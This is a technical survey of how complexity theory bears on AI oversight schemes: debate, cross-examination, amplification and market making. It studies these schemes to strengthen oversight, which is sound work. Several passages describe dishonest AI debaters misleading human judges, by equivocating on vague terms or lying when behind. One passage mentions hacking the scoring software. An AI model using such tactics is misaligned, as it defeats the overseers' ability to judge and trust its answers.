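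Chen and colleagues credit Barbara, Chiesa and Guan with proving in 2025 that no protocol can efficiently verify every computation that uses an oracle. If a computation queries a random oracle many times, and its output depends on every answer being right, the judge would have to check them all. Guan and colleagues review this and earlier results, and confirm that such impossibility theorems hold even when the protocol has to be sound only against efficient cheaters. The "succinct arguments" used in blockchains therefore can't cover every computation that uses an oracle.

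The redundant proof in Kilian's protocol doesn't help either. Redundancy makes inconsistencies in the helper's proof easier to detect, but it doesn't expose a consistent proof that misreports the lawyer's opinion. Without an oracle, a judge can check any claim in NP by reading a fixed number of bits of a suitably written proof. Fortnow proved that relative to some oracle, reading n^k bits is not enough for all of NP, whatever the constant k. Suppose a claim is true if the oracle answers "yes" to some string of n^(2k) bits. A judge who can read only n^k bits of the proof can't find out which string to ask about.

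The same obstacle affects proof systems in ordinary software. Many programs use hash functions or digital signatures, and engineers have redesigned these functions to suit the available proof systems. In *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, Chiesa and Liu (2020) proved several impossibility results for natural oracles and took them as strong evidence that this redesign is unavoidable. The same workaround isn't available for human judgment, such as a lawyer's, because nobody can redesign it to suit a proof system.

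### Oracles that also answer algebraic questions

If the tenants' adviser could somehow answer at (5, 7), the sumcheck protocol would work again. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson turned this observation into a definition in 2008, which Comer and Duve (2023), in *Algebrization*, explain. An extension Ã of an oracle A is a family of polynomials that agree with A on every string of 0s and 1s but also have values at other points, such as (5, 7). Their degree in each variable must stay below a fixed limit. The statement that class D contains class C algebrizes if

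C^A ⊆ D^Ã for every oracle A and every extension Ã of A,

where the superscript shows which oracle the algorithms in the class may query. The theorem that IP contains PSPACE algebrizes. A judge who can query the extension can verify any computation that uses polynomial memory and the original oracle. The protocol stays the same, and the judge queries Ã in its last step. According to Guan and colleagues, MIP = NEXP algebrizes as well.

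The contract shows how powerful such a query would be. We add 24 blank clauses that the lawyer approves, to make 1,024, and number them all in binary using ten bits. We then use the extension modulo 101 that has degree at most 1 in each of the ten variables. If the lawyer approves every clause, the extension equals 1 everywhere. If she rejects only clause 637, it differs from 1 at about 90% of all points. One algebraic question at a random point would therefore expose the bad clause about nine times out of ten, while an ordinary question about a random clause would expose it once in a thousand. This works because each value of the extension can combine the lawyer's opinions on all the clauses, as the formula for (5, 7) combined the adviser's opinions on all four leases.

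Before Aaronson and Wigderson's work, Fortnow had shown that IP = PSPACE holds for any oracle with an algebraic extension of this kind built into it. He offered this as evidence in a dispute about why theorems on interactive proofs fail to relativize. In *The Great Oracle Debate of 1993* (Fortnow, 2009), he recalls arguing the point with Russell Impagliazzo. Impagliazzo, Sanjeev Arora and Umesh Vazirani had attributed the failure to local checkability, the ability to check a computation by looking at small pieces of it. Fortnow thought the algebra was responsible, and replied that local checkability does relativize if the checker can point to a long question in the written proof instead of copying it out.

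His explanation is bad news for human oversight, because people can check an argument piece by piece but can't extend their opinions to a polynomial. For a database, a trusted party could compute the extension from the stored entries. Chen and colleagues give a protocol for oracles of this type in which the judge makes only one query. To compute the extension for a person's judgment, someone would first have to collect that person's answer to every possible question.

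### Does a proof result have to relativize to matter for AI safety?

In 2025 the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute proposed the heuristic that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize" (quoted by Chen and colleagues). The team assumes that the judges in AI oversight are people and that nobody can write a person's judgment out as a circuit. A theorem that fails when an oracle is present gives no assurance about a protocol that depends on people's answers. Guan and colleagues also favor relativizing results because nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have, and a result that holds for every oracle doesn't depend on knowing them.

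The premise that the judge is a person doesn't always hold. The team exempts cases where a stronger verifier is available and cites self-proving models, whose judge is an algorithm. Lean is another such verifier. Methods that don't relativize are usable in these cases.

Training a neural network to predict people's answers, as developers routinely do, only partly solves the problem that nobody can write human judgment out as a circuit. The network is an explicit computation, so a helper could use a non-relativizing protocol to prove what it would output for a given contract. But the judge would still need some other reason to believe that the lawyer agrees with the network.

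The step from oracle theorems to human judges is the most open to dispute. A theorem that fails for some oracles, or for almost all of them, may still hold for a particular one. Fortnow argues that results about random oracles shouldn't count as evidence about computation without an oracle, because a random oracle contains a lot of information and an empty one contains none. Overseers do have something like an oracle, so his objection doesn't apply directly. But human judgment isn't random either, and a protocol might exploit its regularities. Chen et al. and Guan et al. both get around the impossibility theorems when the computation is robust, meaning that one bad answer in a thousand can't change the outcome. Chen et al.'s one-query protocol doesn't require robustness, but it works only if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial.

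The team calls its rule a heuristic partly because it hasn't defined exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result. It would welcome a counterexample, since methods that don't relativize are often more powerful. It also considers relativizing necessary but not sufficient. Giving the judge and the helper the same oracle captures human intuition and its limits, but leaves out the limits of the AI system's intuition. To model those, the team points to work that uses a second oracle.

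## What does a second, opposing helper add?

Suppose a judge must decide whether a lawyer would approve all 1,000 clauses of a contract. With a single helper, the judge may have to ask the lawyer about most of them. With a second helper who wants to prove the first one wrong, the judge needs to ask about only one. The first helper claims that the lawyer would approve every clause. The second names a clause, say 637, and the judge asks the lawyer about it. If the lawyer rejects it, the second helper wins. Otherwise, the first does. The second helper can therefore win exactly when the contract contains a clause the lawyer would reject.

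The counting argument against a single helper relied on a dishonest helper repeating what an honest one would say. The first helper can still do that, but it can't stop its opponent from pointing to clause 637.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. In their debate game, two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

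"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge who asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for any destination is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, but a debate follows a single path through it, here the one about the passport. Each debater steers toward the other's weakest point, so if both play as well as possible, the side that wins on this path is the side that the whole tree supports.

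The debates serve mainly to train the models. A trained model can answer a new question without holding a debate.

Theorems about debate treat the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and cover only yes-or-no questions. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". The debate decides a problem correctly if, for every question, the debater arguing for the correct answer wins when both play optimally.

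### Why debate equals PSPACE

In a quantified formula, "there is" or "for every" introduces each variable. Such a formula defines a debate in which Alice chooses the value of each "there is" variable and Bob chooses the value of each "for every" variable, in the order the variables appear. The judge then plugs in the values. Alice wins if the result is true, and Bob wins if it is false.

For example, the statement "there is an x such that for every y, x OR NOT y" is true, and Alice can win by playing x = 1, since the formula then holds whatever Bob plays. But if she plays x = 0, Bob can play y = 1 and win.

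The statement "there is an x such that for every y, x differs from y" is false, and Bob wins by copying Alice's move. The order of the moves matters. If Bob had to choose y first, Alice could always pick the other value, so "for every y there is an x that differs from y" is true.

Every problem in PSPACE can take this form. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's *Alternation* (1981) gives the construction, which resembles an earlier one by Walter Savitch. The debate follows the single helper's halving protocol, except that Bob, not a coin, chooses the half to check. Consider a program with 100 bits of memory, which finishes within 2^100 steps if it finishes at all. Alice claims that it answers "yes" and states what its memory contains halfway through. Bob picks a half to dispute, and they repeat the process on that half. After 100 rounds, in which Alice sends only 10,000 bits in total, they have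 narrowed the dispute to one step, which the judge checks.

Her claim can be written as a quantified formula: there is a midpoint such that for either half there is a midpoint, and so on. Choosing a half at random could miss the false one, but an optimal Bob always picks a false half, so he catches every false claim.

Conversely, debate can't solve any problem outside PSPACE, because the same polynomial-memory tree search that limits a single helper can also determine who wins a debate. The search scores a win for Alice as 1 and a loss as 0, then takes the largest value where Alice moves and the smallest where Bob moves. In the formula "x differs from y", Bob can make Alice lose after either of her moves, so the tree has the value 0 and the answer is "no". In "x OR NOT y", Alice can guarantee a win by choosing x = 1, so the tree has the value 1 and the answer is "yes".

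### Why an oracle does no harm

For problems with explicit rules, a single helper can already prove everything in PSPACE, so adding an opponent expands the class of problems the judge can verify only when the judge relies on an oracle.

The sumcheck protocol failed because the judge needed the tenants' adviser's opinion at x = 5 and y = 7, where no lease exists. In a debate, Alice and Bob choose only 0s and 1s, so the judge asks the adviser about an actual lease. When they debate a program that consults an oracle, if the last disputed step is one of the program's queries, the judge makes the same query. The tree search works too, because the algorithm can send the oracle any question that the judge would ask.

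Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, state that debate equals PSPACE relative to every oracle. The only proof they give is "By simulation." They require the PSPACE program's oracle queries to fit in its limited memory. Otherwise, it could make exponentially long queries, which the judge would not have time to write down.

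Debate can settle whether a random oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of strings of a given length, the question Chang and colleagues used to separate IP from PSPACE. For strings of 100 bits, Alice first claims an answer. She then says whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even for the strings that start with 0 and for those that start with 1, and the judge checks that the two statements fit her claim. If the claim is false, at least one of the statements is false too, and Bob challenges it. Alice then splits that half by the next bit in the same way. After 100 rounds a single string remains, and the judge asks the oracle about it. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting the primes up to 2^n, where the judge does some addition and subtraction and tests one number for primality.

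Bob's value as an opponent depends on how well he chooses what to say. Russell and Sundaram also considered debates in which the second debater speaks at random. Relative to every oracle, these debates decide exactly the problems that have an interactive proof with one helper, so a random opponent adds nothing beyond the judge's own coin flips.

### What each extra round buys

If the number of statements is fixed in advance, debate can decide less than PSPACE. With one statement from Alice, the judge checks a certificate, and the class is NP. If Bob may reply once, the debate covers claims of the form "there is an x such that for every y...". The vacation question fits this form if the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one.

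Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", which raises the class by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Chandra and colleagues give the matching theorem for machines that alternate a fixed number of times. Most theorists expect each level to be larger than the one below, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, every extra statement in a short debate adds power, which is not true of a short conversation with a single helper.

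### Earlier work on competing helpers

The theorem behind debate is much older than its use in AI safety. Chandra and colleagues presented early versions of their work in 1976. They studied an imaginary machine that can branch in two ways. At some steps it succeeds if at least one branch succeeds, and at others only if all of them do. In polynomial time, this machine can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary one can solve with polynomial memory. If it is instead limited to polynomial memory, it can solve exactly those that an ordinary machine can solve in exponential time.

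Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz later introduced refereed games, in which the judge exchanges private messages with two competing helpers. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) credits Feige and Joe Kilian with showing that one round of such questioning can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and polynomially many rounds exactly those in EXP. The catalogue entry *Class Description* notes that the judge in a refereed game can hide information from the helpers. If the judge's coin flips are public, the class drops from EXP to PSPACE.

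This extra power is harder to use with human judgment. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* traces the protocol for EXP to the same algebraic technique as IP = PSPACE. The upper bound, by contrast, holds relative to every oracle. A later proposal, cross-examination, goes beyond PSPACE without the algebra by letting debaters question each other in a new way.

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits from a suitably formatted debate, however long the debate is. The debaters write their moves in a redundant code. At the end, the debater arguing for "yes" adds a proof that either a judge who read everything would have ruled for "yes" or the opponent encoded its moves badly. The judge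 spot-checks this proof. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, later found a construction that keeps the encoded debate nearly as short as the description of the original debate's rules.

Reading short excerpts of the debate is not enough when the judge depends on an oracle. Russell and Sundaram show that for a random oracle and any fixed k, a judge who reads at most n^k bits of the debate can't decide even every problem in NP. The judge in the basic theorem reads the whole transcript, whose length may be any polynomial in n.

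Competing helpers also have a commercial use, since a customer who rents computing power can give the same job to two cloud companies. *Refereed Delegation of Computation* (2013), by Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum, describes protocols that give the customer the right result as long as at least one server is honest. They built a prototype for Windows programs, called Quin, and ran it on live cloud servers. For circuits with few layers, they also give a one-round protocol that is sound however much computing power the cheating server has, whereas all the one-round protocols then known for a single server were sound only against cheaters with limited computing power. Kol and Raz's protocols let the customer reduce communication by using more rounds. For a circuit with d layers, one round requires communication roughly proportional to d, and r rounds require roughly the r-th root of d.

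### The MNIST experiment

In 2018, language models were still poor at open-ended conversation, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from four or six of its nonzero pixels, chosen at random. The debaters could see the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They announced their digits, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They could choose pixels to mislead the judge but couldn't misreport them. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge then rated as more likely.

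A search program, rather than trained models, chose the debaters' moves. To approximate optimal play, it simulated 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge's verdicts. It tried all nine possible lies for each image, and the liar won the image if any of them succeeded.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change digit | Debate, liar must commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
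| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages give the share of images that the judge got right. The judge did much better when the liar had to commit to a digit, because otherwise any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. Moving second gave a small advantage. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. In most of the successful lies, the liar claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspected that this was because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, which prevented an honest debater from exposing a false 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

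Honesty therefore had an advantage with this judge when both sides played nearly as well as they could. The researchers assigned the roles, so the experiment does not show whether training would produce honest debaters. It also does not isolate the effect of the opponent, because the baseline is random pixels rather than pixels chosen by a single helper.

The same researchers also played an informal game with people as the two debaters and the judge. The debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, argued about it in ordinary language, and could each reveal one pixel to the judge. If the honest player pointed out the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest player would reply that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the spot. The players found it extremely difficult to lie, although nobody collected formal results.

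### What the theorem assumes

The debaters' interests must be strictly opposed. If both could gain from the same verdict, Bob might not challenge a false claim. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, but the judge has no independent test of honesty and might reward them for telling consistent lies. A debater might also hack the software that keeps score so that both win. Refereed games and the cloud protocols avoid part of this problem by assuming that one helper is honest, whereas debate relies on competition to produce honesty.

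In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, but *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that only a few problems come as two-player games of this kind. For a question such as whether to interview a job applicant, the judge's instructions have to create a game that the better answer wins.

The debaters also need to be about equally able, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Developers can arrange this by having one model play both sides. But even equally able debaters may face tasks of very different difficulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in the original theorem, the honest debater may have to simulate a program for exponentially many steps. Later protocols therefore limit how much computation the honest debater needs.

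Irving and colleagues base the practical case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they regard whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. In the formula game, every false claim has a winning reply, but that reply may be very hard to find, and an argument can contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Unlike the judge in the theorem, who never makes a mistake, a human judge may also start out believing the lie.

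Random processes cause a different problem, for which the 2018 paper offers no natural solution. Suppose Alice reports a simulation of 1,000 fair coin flips that all come up heads. Each flip is possible, so Bob can't point to a false step, even though the whole run is extremely unlikely. Here Bob could point to the total number of heads, but the paper expresses doubt that such a statistic always exists. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but the paper predicts that real models would be unable to learn the resulting game, especially for chaotic systems.

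Optimal play is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because one mistake can decide a long debate. In the game about odd and even counts, suppose Alice's overall claim is false and only one of her two statements is false in each round. If Bob picks the false one 99% of the time, he has only about a 37% chance of choosing correctly in all 100 rounds. Once he challenges a true statement, Alice can win by telling the truth for the rest of the debate.

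Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that near-optimal debaters will still try to be honest and convincing, sometimes missing an argument but not trying to mislead, though they call this "far from a solid argument". Whether debaters behave this way depends partly on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values a better argument over exposing a flaw in an existing one. A losing debater also has a reason to gamble on a subtle argument that may turn out to matter, or on a lie, just as Go players who are behind start a large fight.

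Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Both models might learn to be honest and then forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then return to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used such a pool and later versions did not, but the 2018 paper reported no known theory that explained why self-play should settle on optimal play.

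## Do other oversight schemes reach harder problems than debate?

Several other proposals for supervising strong AI systems reach complexity classes at least as large as debate's PSPACE, and probably larger. Like the debate theorem, these results assume that training produces perfect models. Evan Hubinger ranked the proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He treats the human supervisor as a polynomial-time algorithm that can question the model during training. A proposal reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, the supervisor has a strategy under which every perfectly trained model gives the right answer.

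### Amplification and recursive reward modeling

Suppose an adviser must say whether a 300-page lease is fair. She can't read it all, but she can ask a model about parts of it, such as whether chapter 4 contains anything unusual. In imitative amplification, developers train the model to predict the answer she gives with the model's own help. As its predictions improve, it becomes more useful to her, and her answers improve in turn. If training succeeds completely, then for every question q

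M(q) = H(q, M),

where M(q) is the model's answer and H(q, M) is the adviser's answer when she can consult the model.

Such a model answers as the adviser would if she could hand parts of her question to copies of herself, who could divide their parts in the same way, and so on. Paul Christiano named this idealized arrangement HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In weak HCH, the copies exchange ordinary text, which must be short enough to read. In strong HCH, their messages can also contain pointers, which are short references to stored text of any length.

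Approval-based amplification uses scores instead of imitation. The model answers first, and the adviser scores its answer by how close it is to the one she would give with the model's help.

In recursive reward modeling, one model learns to predict the scores a person gives to an AI agent's actions, and developers train the agent to earn high scores from that model. The person scores the actions with help from AI systems trained the same way. Hubinger's analysis covers single-action tasks, where the scoring rule can be the same as in approval-based amplification.

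### Market making

Hubinger proposed another scheme in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, the predictor, estimates how likely a person is to end up accepting a claim. A second model, the adversary, shows her the argument that will move her furthest from that estimate. The predictor then revises its estimate to account for the argument, and the process repeats until the estimate stops changing. Developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

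The estimate works like a price in a prediction market, and the adversary like a trader who can influence the outcome. Suppose two shares cost 50 cents each. The first pays $1 if the person ends up accepting the claim, and the second pays $1 if she doesn't. An argument that would raise her chance of accepting to 80% gives the trader an expected profit of 60% on the first share. An argument that would lower it to 10% gives an expected profit of 80% on the second, so the trader makes that argument. A stable price suggests that no remaining argument would change her mind much.

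For this to work, the adversary must care only about its next argument. Otherwise, it could earn more by releasing information in small pieces.

Hubinger argues that the final estimate reflects every argument that might have persuaded the person, while debate covers only the best arguments for two positions. But the person could still reach a wrong answer. One commenter objected that the predictor learns to predict only what the person would think after reading a limited number of arguments, whereas a debate of the same length can settle an exponentially larger tree of arguments. Hubinger's revised procedure lets the adversary query the predictor on other questions. An argument can then build on the predictor's answers to smaller questions, and Hubinger's complexity proofs rely on this.

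### Questioning copies of an opponent

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics puzzles before a judge who didn't know the physics. Judges were meant to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Dishonest debaters often escaped by using vague terms. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "its displacement increases", so water spills over. The claim is true of the ice alone but not of the ice and air together, and the debater could switch between the two meanings.

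The same trick works in a debate about counting primes. The only primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7, but a debater claims there are five, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first part, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent challenges the second, the debater counts 5 there instead and lists 5 and 7.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination. Before choosing which part to challenge, the opponent asks a copy of the debater, restored to the moment it made the claim, whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the second part is false. If it says yes, both parts count 5, so they don't add up to five primes. The opponent can ask several copies, none of which sees the others' answers, and show the judge any contradiction.

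Software can restore an AI model to an earlier state, but human debaters need a substitute. One option is to give each debater a partner who waits outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the question Bob was asked. Alice's partner then sees both answers, and Alice's team wins if her partner can tell which came from Bob's partner. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version. They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but gave no figures.

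Two more recent papers use the term for a weaker rule. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 paper, one debater carries out a computation, and the other either accepts it or points to an error, which keeps the class at PSPACE/poly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses "cross-examiner" for a debater who can accept each step of a computation or stop and dispute it.

### The ranking and its correction

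Six days after publishing his list, Hubinger showed that three of the schemes reach further than he had first proved.

| Scheme | First list | Corrected list |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating an unaided person | P | P |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification, weak HCH | PSPACE | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modeling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | EXP | EXP |
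| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
| Imitative amplification, strong HCH | R | R |
| Market making with pointers | R | R |

R contains the problems for which some program always gives the correct yes-or-no answer in finite time. It is larger than NEXP but smaller than RE, which also contains the question of whether a given program ever stops.

Geoffrey Irving summarised the results differently, placing amplification at PSPACE and market making at R. Hubinger's correction supersedes the PSPACE claim, and the R claim applies only to market making with pointers. Irving also doubts that R will remain the right class for market making once theorists account for practical obstacles, such as the limited supply of human data, although he has no formal model of this.

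### EXP, one memory cell at a time

In Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH, each copy of the person carries out one step of a program. A copy receives the full contents of the program's memory, updates them and passes them to the next copy. When the program stops, the copies pass the verdict back up the chain. This works only if the memory fits into a message that a person can read. A program that runs for 2^100 steps may use 2^100 cells of memory, which nobody could write down.

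In the improved proof, each question is about one cell. The memory is a numbered row of cells, with a head that changes the cell it is on and moves by at most one cell per step. A cell's contents after a given step, including whether the head is there, depend only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier.

A copy therefore works out what cell 57 held after step 1,000 by asking three other copies what cells 56, 57 and 58 held after step 999, then applying the program's rule to their answers. Each of those copies asks three more about step 998, and so on back to step 0, when the memory held only the program's input.

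Suppose the program stops within 2^100 steps and leaves its verdict in cell 0. The person asks what cell 0 held after step 2^100. That step number has only 101 binary digits, so every question is short and each copy does little work, even though the whole tree of questions is enormous.

Many of the questions repeat. The tree for cell 57 after step 1,000 has 3^1,000 branches but only about a million different questions. Repetition is also why weak HCH can't go beyond EXP if every chain of questions ends. There are only exponentially many questions short enough to ask, so an exponential-time algorithm could answer each one once and store the result.

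Market making reaches EXP in much the same way. The person accepts an argument about a cell only if it cites the predictor's answers about the previous step and applies the program's rule correctly. If the predictor is right about step 999 but wrong about step 1,000, the adversary can change the person's mind with the correct argument. The only predictor whose answers no argument can overturn is therefore one that is right about every cell, starting from step 0.

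Debate can't use this method. Bob could challenge one of Alice's claims about the previous step, then one about the step before that, but reaching step 0 would take 2^100 rounds. Repeatedly halving the computation would take only 100 rounds, but Alice would have to state the entire contents of memory at each midpoint. If she can only describe them vaguely, she can defend each half of the computation under a different reading of the description.

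### How cross-examination reaches NEXP

Cross-examination lets the judge rely on an object that is too large for anyone to write down. In the tiling problem, Alice claims that a set of patterned tiles can cover a floor of 10^60 tiles with all touching edges matching. Bob asks one copy of Alice which tile is in row 5, column 9, and another copy which tile is in row 5, column 10. Neither copy knows what he asked the other, so an answer can depend only on the position he asked about. If both copies would always give the same answer for a given position, Alice has in effect committed to a complete floor.

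If no valid floor exists, Alice's floor must contain two touching tiles that don't match, and Bob shows the judge the copies' answers for those two positions. If valid floors exist, Alice's copies can all answer from the same one, such as the first in an agreed order, so Bob has no mismatch to show. Either way, the judge reads only a few short answers.

In the proof of MIP = NEXP, the helpers also commit to a floor, but the random checks work only if the floor is encoded as a polynomial. In cross-examination, Bob picks the faulty pair of tiles, so the floor needs no encoding and the proof still works with an oracle. For example, if a designer has to decide whether two tiles match, the judge asks her about the one pair that Bob names.

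Bob must already know where the mismatch is, because he could not find it among 10^60 tiles by asking questions. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of the same model and that each knows how the other will answer. If Alice's copies answer at random, Bob knows how likely each answer is, and he can repeat a question until two answers conflict.

This assumption makes the game unstable. When no valid floor exists, Alice doesn't want Bob to predict where the flaw in hers is. But her copies must agree with one another, and they can't coordinate without Bob knowing. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where partners lose unless they make the same move. A pair that always plays rock loses to a pair that always plays paper. If partners each choose at random instead, they match only a third of the time.

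Barnes and colleagues think that cross-examination therefore has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. If so, "optimal play" needs a more careful definition. The argument for NEXP still works if the rules commit Alice to her answers before Bob responds, but in ordinary training both sides keep adapting and might never settle.

Complexity theorists had studied related games much earlier. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) gave new characterizations of NEXP using games in which players may lack information or forget their own moves. A debater questioned through separate copies resembles a player who forgets.

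Feigenbaum (1998) pointed out in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* that games in which both players see everything lead to PSPACE under many variations of the rules. No known complexity class corresponds as firmly to games with hidden information. The NEXP result may therefore depend more than debate's PSPACE result on details such as who remembers what.

### Pointers and unlimited memory

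Pointers remove the limit on memory in amplification. In strong HCH, a copy can pass on a Turing machine's memory, whatever its size, with two pointers, one to the text on the left of the machine's head and one to the text on the right. The next copy changes one symbol, updates the pointers and passes them on. The chain can simulate any program that eventually stops, so strong HCH reaches R, the class of decidable problems.

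This does not extend to RE. If a program never stops, the chain of questions never ends. A model would then satisfy M(q) = H(q, M) whether it always answered "it stops" or always answered "it doesn't", so even perfect training doesn't determine the answer.

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute describes a form of debate that reaches RE, based on an idea from Christiano. Alice claims that a program stops. She commits to a table of the program's memory, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell, where the last row shows the program stopping. If her claim is false, either the first row doesn't match the input or some later cell doesn't follow from the three cells above it.

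Bob gives the judge a pointer to the faulty cell. If the cell is not in the first row, the judge uses the pointer to reach the three cells above it, reads all four and applies the program's rule. The row number may be too long for the judge to read, so the judge has to use the pointer without knowing the number and needs some guarantee that each move leads to the right neighbour.

No real computer has unlimited memory, and the team presents the design as a curiosity. It completes the team's comparison of what each class requires:

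| Class | With explicit rules | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted helper | Two competing helpers |
| NEXP | Two helpers who cannot communicate | Two competing helpers, with cross-examination |
| RE | Two such helpers who share entangled particles | Two competing helpers, with pointers into a table of unlimited size |

Competition between the helpers avoids the need for polynomials but requires a stronger assumption about them. The theorem MIP = NEXP allows both helpers to work together to deceive the judge, whereas cross-examination requires at least one debater who wants to expose the other's errors and can find them.

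### Perfect models and the ones people can build

Hubinger proved only lower bounds, so some of the schemes might solve harder problems than his list shows. His results also don't give the person a way to check an answer. She can trust it only if she already knows that training has produced a perfect model.

Small errors can accumulate quickly in amplification. Suppose copies pass a program's memory along a chain of 10,000 steps, and each copy gets its step right 99.9% of the time. The chain finishes without an error only about once in 22,000 attempts. Imitative amplification has no opposing helper to find the mistake.

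A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that such results can't support the safety of any real system. A perfectly trained model in one of these schemes would solve problems outside P, which no machine can do in practice. Since nobody can build such a model, a safety argument that describes only perfect models doesn't establish the safety of the models developers will actually train.

This objection relies on the unproved belief that PSPACE is larger than P when it is applied to debate, but schemes that reach EXP face it without that assumption, because EXP is known to be larger than P. Hubinger's correction, which made amplification look more powerful, therefore also strengthened this part of the objection. However, computers can solve small cases of problems outside P, so a model could still be perfect on a limited range of questions.

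Hubinger replied that the proofs are best read as analogies that indicate how powerful each scheme could be in theory. He agreed that arguments about perfect models don't necessarily carry over to real ones, but didn't consider this bad news for the schemes. He thinks it means researchers need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models. Irving also values the rankings as a rough guide, because people are unreliable judges and, other things being equal, a scheme that reaches a higher class should give them more help in noticing problems.

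Another commenter noted that if P stands for what people can solve, the objection's first premise becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much less plausible. The original commenter took P literally because Hubinger assumes that people can solve every problem in P. The second commenter answered that this assumption is wrong. People can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P, and they can solve a satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability in general is thought to lie outside P.

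The analogy is more convincing for debate than for the other schemes. In the PSPACE proof, the debaters narrow a disagreement until the judge can settle it, which is how people expect real debates to work. In the proofs for amplification and market making, people track the contents of a computer's memory, which nobody expects them to do in practice. An adviser who could follow any exponential-time program this way might still fail to divide a question about a lease into parts that her copies could answer separately.

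## How cheap can a debate be for the judge and for the honest debater?

Suppose Alice claims that a lawyer would reject exactly 12 of a contract's 1,000 clauses, and Bob disagrees. Bob can't win just by naming a bad clause, because Alice admits there are some. Alice therefore writes one line for each clause, stating whether the lawyer would reject it and keeping a running count of rejections. Bob then points to a line he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that line.

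For example, Alice's line for clause 636 might end with a count of 8, and her line for clause 637 might read "rejected, 9 so far". If Bob points to line 637, the judge checks that 8 plus 1 is 9 and asks the lawyer about clause 637. Alice wins if the count is right and the lawyer rejects the clause, and otherwise Bob wins.

If the true number isn't 12, at least one of Alice's lines must be wrong. Bob can find a wrong one by working through the contract himself and finding the first line where her record differs from his. Everything above that line is correct, so the line must either misreport an opinion or add incorrectly. With more computing power, Alice could choose a different place for the mistake, but she couldn't remove it. If her record is correct, every line Bob might point to will pass the check.

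### Doubly efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this device in their 2023 paper on doubly efficient debate. They model a task as a program that runs for T steps and can send l-bit queries to an oracle that represents human judgment. In practice, the program would be a set of written instructions that a language model follows.

The model tracks the time each honest debater needs, the time the judge needs, and the number of questions the judge asks the oracle. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, then every such program has a debate with these costs, up to constant factors:

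- T log T for each honest debater
- l log T for the judge
- a fixed number of questions to the oracle, however large T is

An honest debater always wins and only has to run the program once. The log T factor comes from the line numbers, which get longer as the record grows. If a contract has a million clauses instead of 1,000, the clause number grows from 10 binary digits to 20, but the judge still asks the lawyer about one clause.

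The judge's time must depend on l, because the judge has to read the question it asks the lawyer. This is consistent with Russell and Sundaram's theorem that, when the oracle is random, no fixed power of n bounds how much the judge must read for every problem in NP, because the questions to the oracle can be longer than that.

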